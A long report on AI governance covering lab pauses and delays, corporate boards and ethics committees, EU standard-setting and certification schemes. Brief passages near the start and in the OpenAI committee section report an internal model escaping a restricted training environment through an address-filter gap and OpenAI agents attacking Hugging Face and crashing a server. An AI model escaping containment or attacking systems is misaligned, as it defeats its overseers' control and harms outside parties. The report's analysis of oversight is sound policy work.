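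The new controls did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter on internet addresses. OpenAI paused training again, until 1 October. The August changes did alter how OpenAI developed its models, but three weeks after restarting its largest run, the company still could not contain them reliably.

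OpenAI wrote further rules after this second incident. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. In October, OpenAI cut off internet access during frontier training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI wrote most of its rules on containment during training after its incidents, although a framework is supposed to settle the response before the danger appears.

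### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress to give work on preventing risks time to catch up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic did not cite an incident as the reason for the delay. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

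He also announced a smaller experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it and got a median postponement of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is so much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's staff can keep improving methods with the models they already have, and the next model benefits from that work when its training starts.

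The same group estimates that the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up while AI was rapidly taking over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so this does not independently confirm the group's estimates. All these numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development.

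Olle Häggström, who had supported Metzinger's complaints about the EU guidelines, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that the offer's inadequacy nearly left him speechless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to Amodei's wider strategy of having Anthropic lead the industry so that others copy its safety practices, because leading also makes them race faster. Lifland considers the measures a step in the right direction, though he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then an agreement with China.

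Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, so the number of days doesn't fully measure its effect. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the model's abilities arrive almost on time. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the work was worthwhile, because companies disclose so little about how they guard their weights.

Anthropic removed its pause commitment nine months before it announced the delay, so a company can evidently slow down without having promised to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The old commitment would have required Anthropic to halt for as long as the safeguards were missing, unless it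 used the escape clause. The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, short enough for each company to keep its competitive position. When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, he said that the next model must meet a "higher standard" than the company could satisfy at the time, but that passage includes no threshold or test that an outsider could use in January to check whether Anthropic had met it.

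## Can boards and ethics committees stop a project?

Even when a safety framework calls for a pause, someone has to order it and managers have to obey. Companies have given this job to three kinds of body with very different powers. An outside advisory council offers opinions, and its members can resign or speak publicly if the company ignores them. An internal review committee, usually of senior employees, can reject a project as long as management lets its decisions stand. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and a trust can do so indirectly if it chooses the directors.

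### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise the company on difficult uses of AI such as facial recognition. Google had published a set of AI principles the year before, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. The council was due to meet four times in 2019 and publish a summary of its discussions. It had no power to reject a product, and Google did not have to follow its advice.

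The members included the head of a drone company, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

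The council never met, so the episode provides no evidence on whether outside advice changes products. It does show how easily a company can close a body that exists only at its invitation. Google's employees had more leverage than its advisers, and they used it against the council.

### Axon's ethics board

In 2018 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts on policing, law and technology. Although its members were outsiders, the board did much of the work of a review committee, because Axon consulted it on products before launch. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out.

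In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and on 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. This plan was much broader than the trial the board had just rejected.

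Nine of the twelve members resigned. Smith paused the project on 5 June and said he regretted their departure. Later that year, Axon created a new advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, a feature the company had dropped on its first board's advice. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led that board, told the Associated Press he was worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny.

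The board's vote did not stop Smith from announcing the drones. The later resignations probably helped to stop him, although the plan had also drawn wide public criticism. Advisers who resign cannot use that form of pressure again, and Axon chose their replacements.

Committees of employees can refuse work with much less publicity. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, after an internal review raised the risk of racial and gender bias. Few companies describe such refusals, so outsiders mostly have to judge these committees by their written rules. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of its general counsel and three officials responsible for AI or technology risk. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 25% on whether it has an executive risk officer with sufficient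 resources, and 0% on whether a committee advises management on risky decisions. They graded G42's document, so the scores don't show whether its board has ever turned a project down.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

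On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The directors gave staff and investors little further explanation. Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

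Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. OpenAI later hired a law firm to review the dismissal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the company reported the firm's conclusion that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

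Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, disputed that safety had nothing to do with Altman's firing. She said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the board could not do its job because it could not rely on what management told it.

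The crisis is only indirect evidence about whether a board could stop a project, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. They used their legal power to remove Altman, but the people who knew how to build OpenAI's models were free to leave, and Microsoft had the money and computers to let them start again. A board that wanted to halt a project against the wishes of staff and investors would face the same threat. It might do better if it could give a specific reason, such as a failed safety test.

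### OpenAI's committees today

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. Fortune (2024) reported that he left that September, when the committee, which had previously only made recommendations, gained the authority to delay launches. OpenAI said the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board". The company appointed Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chairman, and D'Angelo as another member. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns went beyond threats to humanity's existence to the whole range of safety and security issues in widely used AI.

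The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the change. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed the restructuring, explains that the committee now belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can require safeguards, including a halt to a release. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation appoints and can remove those directors.

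The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, sits below the board committee and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

Kolter has given the clearest evidence that the committee uses its power. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is better evidence than most companies offer because it concerns decisions, not just rules. But, as Not For Private Gain notes, the public doesn't know which models were involved, when or why. Kolter's description could fit either a two-day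 delay to finish paperwork or a month spent fixing a dangerous flaw.

The committee also has practical weaknesses. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. When the group published its report in September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so if the Foundation dismissed the company's directors, most of its own directors would be removing themselves from the company's board.

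The attorneys general had required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who advises CAISI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. He joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote, so he appears to meet the requirement. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

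Even an independent committee can act only on what it knows. During the events that led to OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June 2026 but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee at the time. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. A veto over releases could not have prevented an attack that began in an internal test. The committee's remit also covers model development, but to intervene, its members would have needed to hear about the problem within days.

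Accounts conflict about whether the team that informs the committee still exists. The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic divides oversight between an employee and a group of outsiders. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the employee, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy. In 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders and its chief science officer. As a founder, he is harder to ignore than a junior compliance officer, but he also has a large stake in the company's success.

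The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect some of Anthropic's directors, but it has no direct veto over a model. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They elect directors through a special class of shares, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that these directors would eventually make up a majority of the board. That majority could replace the chief executive. The Trust appointed the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps to the board in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers it selects.

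| Body | Who is on it | Power over a model | Limits on that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders | Recommends safeguards | Leadership can reject its advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the Foundation | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Part-time members, with no known staff of their own |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One member of staff | Approves relevant development and release decisions | The board can change the policy |
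| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake | Elects directors; can demand outside review of Risk Reports | A large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers |

The board must consult the Trust before changing the scaling policy, but it doesn't need the Trust's consent. The policy's own rules therefore allowed the removal of the pause commitment in February 2026. There seems to be no public record, comparable to Kolter's testimony, of the officer or the Trust refusing a release. They may never have objected, management may have dropped doubtful plans before asking them, or Anthropic may have kept a refusal private.

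Anthropic also relies on its employees. It promises to show the full text of each Risk Report to at least 200 of them, and staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously. If such a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The events of 2023 at OpenAI suggest that a few hundred well-informed employees could restrain management at least as much as a committee could.

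The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. These grades also cover the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives.

### What other large companies disclose

Most companies that use AI do not build frontier models, and the evidence on their boards comes mainly from what they tell shareholders. The accounting firm EY examined the filings of 80 of the 100 largest US companies in 2025. It found that 48% mentioned AI when describing how the board oversees risk, up from 16% a year earlier, and that 40% had made at least one board committee responsible for overseeing AI, up from 11%.

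Boards cannot have changed their habits as quickly as these figures rose, so some of the increase must come from companies describing what they already did. A sentence in a filing is evidence that a committee's duties include AI. To show how this affects practice, a researcher would need to know which projects the committee saw and what happened to them, and companies don't have to publish that.

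Some shareholders have pressed companies for more disclosure and board oversight of AI. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, a proposal for a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43% that June. A proposal that Amazon create a board committee on AI won only around a tenth. Investors seem more willing to ask for information than to tell a board how to organise itself. Such votes are usually advisory in the United States, so even a majority would not have forced the companies to act.

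### What the EU code asks of a board

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about who should do what. Its Commitment 8 applies to signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the makers of the most advanced models. It addresses the "management body", which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines by two functions, running the company and supervising the people who run it. Different people, or different parts of one board, may perform these functions.

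Measure 8.1 assigns the four responsibilities for severe risks to different people or bodies:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the supervising directors, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring belongs to an executive who does not also run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer.
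- Assurance, meaning a check on whether the whole system works, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the supervising directors or another independent body.

This resembles the "three lines of defence" long used in banking. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) applies that model to AI developers, with researchers in the first line, risk managers in the second and internal auditors in the third. It suggests that the first line report to the chief executive and the other two to the board or its committees, so that directors can learn of problems without relying on the people responsible for them. It places an ethics board, if the company has one, alongside the auditors.

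Measure 8.2 requires the management body to oversee whether these people have the resources they need. This could matter for Kolter's committee, which has no known staff of its own. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture". Signs of such a culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and pay and promotion that don't reward excessive risk-taking.

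The Commission published a report on how to interpret Commitment 8 on 28 October 2026. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which DG CNECT thinks most needs clarification. It analyses the measure's wording, purpose and legal context, compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The report came out more than a year after the code, so companies had already designed their first arrangements without it.

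Commitment 8 requires a company to name an overseer and provide resources, but it does not expressly give that overseer a veto. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, fits this commitment into the company's existing structure. For EU purposes, it assigns oversight of systemic risk to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in Europe. They and the Safety and Security Committee receive important changes to the framework. The framework does not describe any power of the Irish directors to stop a training run or a release, and they supervise a subsidiary of the company that builds the models.

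## Who writes AI standards, and do they change how AI is built?

A committee of competing companies, consultants, academics and campaigners has to agree on the text of a standard, so no company can rewrite one alone, as it can its own board policy. The committees that write European AI standards also help decide what the AI Act means in practice.

### The route to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring staff or running critical infrastructure. For example, it requires developers to reduce these systems' risks to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level.

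A harmonised standard normally goes through five stages:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks the standards bodies to cover particular legal requirements. For the AI Act it named ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. **Drafting.** Experts join through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, and write a draft in a working group. Commission officials attend and advise but do not write the text.
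3. **Public enquiry.** The national bodies open the draft to comments from anyone interested.
4. **Formal vote.** The national bodies vote on the final text. Groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment take part in the discussions but have no vote.
5. **Review and citation.** The Commission compares the standard with the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, with an annex that matches each legal requirement to a clause.

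Once the standard is cited, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. A company may comply another way, but then it has to demonstrate compliance itself. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter that opened an inquiry in September 2025, the European Ombudsman observes that following the standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance.

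The Commission reviews standards against a checklist, which, according to its reply to that inquiry, includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could repeat the tests. The Commission used the consultancy EY, which has employees on JTC 21, to assess earlier standards, but its own staff review the AI standards. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

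If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do this, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Three years for one standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The table covers its work up to the first citation.

| Date | What happened |
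|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| February 2025 | About a dozen officials review all the drafts and find gaps |
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the original deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and extends the deadline |
| August 2025 | JTC 21 misses the extended deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to speed up the work |
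| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286, on quality management |
| July 2026 | They publish it |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal |

The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the AI Act became law. This caused some of the delay, because the experts began drafting while lawmakers were still changing the requirements.

The subject was also new to harmonised standards, which had previously dealt with safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them as evidence that a product respects fundamental rights, according to two academics cited in *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. An engineer can measure how fast a fabric burns, but there is no agreed limit on how much more often a hiring system may reject women than men.

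The experts also lost time arguing over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. One of them told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the European standard on quality management. The editor of the international standard worked for Microsoft and also edited this item at JTC 21. Opponents replied that the international standard was about organisations, while the AI Act is about products. "Risk" also has a different meaning in the two texts. In the ISO standard, it refers to risks to the organisation, which an expert on both committees said would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits.

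The Commission agreed that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a new standard, EN 18286. The large companies did not get what they wanted on this question, but the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected big companies of stalling because they preferred to work at ISO, but there is no direct evidence of this in the investigation.

### The shortcut of October 2025

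By October 2025 the standards were six months late, and the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, their technical boards decided that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

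The two bodies called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said the enquiry would remain open to everyone. People who report a flaw during an enquiry normally hope it will be fixed before publication, but under the new procedure, when the national bodies skip the vote, the committee deals with comments in the next version of the standard. Companies could then build their systems around the flawed version, which could already carry a presumption of conformity.

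Choosing "already-active experts" makes sense if speed is the priority, because newcomers would need months to catch up, but it also favours people whose employers can pay them to attend every meeting. A representative of a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

The formal approval vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that the standard had come out. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Some accounts date the standard to July and others to October because publication and citation are separate steps.

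The standard covers the duty in Article 17 of the AI Act to have a quality management system, which includes procedures for design, testing, documentation and monitoring after sale. The other standards were still unfinished on 21 October, so companies had an official way to show that they were well organised before they had one to show that a system was accurate, secure or properly supervised by people.

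### How the missing standards delayed the law

EU lawmakers responded to the delays by amending the AI Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, cite the "delayed preparation of standards" as a cause of higher compliance costs than expected. They also cite member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment systems that the Act needs.

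| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Sources differ on when the EU adopted the amendment. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. The regulation records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and that the Council, which represents the member states, decided on 29 June. It is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 27 July as the date it took effect, six days before the original duties would have started.

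The Commission had proposed a more flexible delay, in which the duties would begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available. Lawmakers instead fixed the start at the latest dates possible under that proposal. This gave companies a firm date to plan for and removed a possible reason to stall, because the duties will now begin whether or not the standards are finished. But people affected by high-risk systems will have to wait until then even if JTC 21 finishes early.

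### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom colleagues had named in posts, and checked a few further sources such as conference biographies. It found 143 people:

| Represents | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
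| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the group's count covers less than three quarters of them. The group says there is no reason to think that people from one kind of organisation are more likely than others to list their membership online. That is hard to check, and a consultant looking for clients might well be keener to advertise membership than a civil servant.

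A March 2025 survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness gave a different result. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey, the Commission had written to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Different categories could explain some of the gap, since a freelance consultant might count as independent in the survey and as a consultancy in the campaigners' table. Outsiders can't compare the two sets of categories because the survey results are on an internal platform.

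Even a precise membership list would show only part of each company's influence. One officer on a national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company with offices in several countries can also join several national bodies. An anonymous expert described seeing "people from seven different countries raising their hands" and then finding that they all had the same line manager. People from Microsoft regularly headed at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national body has agreed, but they can still influence how that body reaches it.

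Civil society has a stronger position on JTC 21 than these numbers suggest. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU funds these organisations, including an average of €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions. This money has to cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery, not only AI.

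The Commission defends a large role for industry, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to ban such people, but it does not justify withholding their employers' names from the public.

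### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to require consultants to name their clients.

The committee's rules make all of this difficult. Members may not reveal who else was at a meeting, and they should not pass working documents to outsiders. When the campaigners asked for the affiliations, the Commission replied that it did not have them. Its officials could see only which national body had appointed each expert.

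The legal dispute concerned the status of a draft. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of the law only when the Official Journal cites it. It added that releasing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, because the national bodies sell the finished standards. European Ombudsman Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public has a right to see the documents behind a standard.

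Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewing the substance of their work and trying to involve civil society more. But she also made several suggestions for greater openness, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

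The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to follow these suggestions, and the Commission has limited power over private bodies. The Commission might gain more power through legislation, and it has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). JTC 21 may finish most of its standards for the AI Act before any new transparency rules take effect.

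### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Nobody can yet say how European standards have changed high-risk AI, because the duties they support have not begun. ISO/IEC 42001 has been available since December 2023, and companies can already be certified to it.

The certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation writes an AI policy, makes people responsible for carrying it out, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and decides how to address them. It compares its measures with a list of 38 controls and has to justify leaving any out. It then audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An outside certification body checks all this, issues a certificate, usually for three years, and returns each year for a smaller audit.

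If a company sold software for ranking job applicants, an auditor would look for evidence that it had assessed the risk of discrimination, put someone in charge of that risk and followed its own procedures. The standard sets no maximum difference between the success rates of men and women, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one sold a much more biased product than the other.

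The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate will cover. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud division announced certification for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Google and Microsoft have also obtained certificates for some of their AI services. These announcements show that large providers wanted the certificate, perhaps because business customers ask for one, but not how many companies have it.

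The certificates also reveal little about what the companies changed to pass. Anthropic had published its safety framework 16 months before it announced its certificate, and large cloud providers already held information security certificates, which use much the same structure of policies and audits. For these firms, certification may have mostly meant documenting existing work. A smaller company with no AI procedures would have to do more to qualify.

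Critics of JTC 21 make a similar point about European standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time working on standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step for finding bias, "and then the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, agreed that standards bodies tend to describe processes instead of outcomes, and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce.

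### What the NIST framework asks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not lead to a certificate. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** establish policies, responsibilities and a culture in which staff take risk seriously.
- **Map:** work out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test and track those risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and plan for failures.

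NIST breaks the functions down into 72 more specific outcomes. Its July 2024 supplement on generative AI describes 12 risks, such as false answers presented with confidence, and suggests more than 200 actions. NIST lets organisations choose the parts they find useful and decide how much risk to tolerate. Two companies can therefore follow the framework equally carefully and reach different decisions about whether to release the same product.

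This freedom makes it hard to count users. An organisation doesn't have to tell NIST that it has adopted the framework, and one that says it has may have applied all 72 outcomes or only a few. When Microsoft signed the White House commitments in July 2023, it separately promised to implement the framework, but did not say what complete implementation would involve.

The US government has had the same difficulty with a better-established NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework of 2014. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that most of the nine agencies responsible for protecting vital industries had no way to determine how much those industries used the framework. Six years after its publication, officials could not reliably tell how many organisations had adopted it or whether it had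 prevented any attacks.

### What older certificates achieved

Researchers know more about two older management standards, ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO 9001 for quality. Both certify procedures without requiring a particular level of performance, so they are reasonable guides to the effects ISO/IEC 42001 might have.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Those certified to ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for each facility's earlier emissions and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner firms were more likely to seek certification. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did not achieve as good a result in the 1990s. Part of the reason may be that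 ISO 14001 had outside auditors from the start, but auditors made no clear difference when Responsible Care added them later.

Certified companies also differ in how seriously they take the procedures. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental results afterwards than those that implemented it poorly. Both groups held the same certificate, so a customer or regulator could not have used it to tell them apart.

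In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared California companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Adopting ISO 9001 seems to have been linked more closely to business results than to safety, which is not its main purpose. Even careful matching can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to adopt the standard.

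A breast implant scandal shows how badly certification can fail when it covers procedures. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had EU approval for its implants, and the German certification body TÜV Rheinland had audited its quality system. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. It had hidden the silicone from the auditors. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certification body had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test products, though it had to act if it saw signs that the products might not meet the requirements.

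Potoski and Prakash, like the researchers who studied Responsible Care, could use emissions figures that US law required plants to report. Repeating their work for ISO/IEC 42001 would take comparable figures on errors, bias or security failures from both certified and uncertified companies.

### Labels on AI images

Technical standards are easier to test, because anyone can check whether a product follows them. One good example is C2PA, a specification for recording where an image, video or sound file came from. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

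When an AI tool creates an image, C2PA software attaches a record that names the tool. The software also calculates a digital fingerprint of the image and signs the whole record with a secret key. If someone later alters the image or the record, the fingerprint or signature no longer matches. The main weakness of C2PA is that the record is easily lost. It is normally stored in the file alongside the image, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites delete it when they process an upload.

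To add an invisible watermark, the generator makes tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see. The watermark usually survives a screenshot, but only someone with a matching detector can read it. Many developers use both methods.

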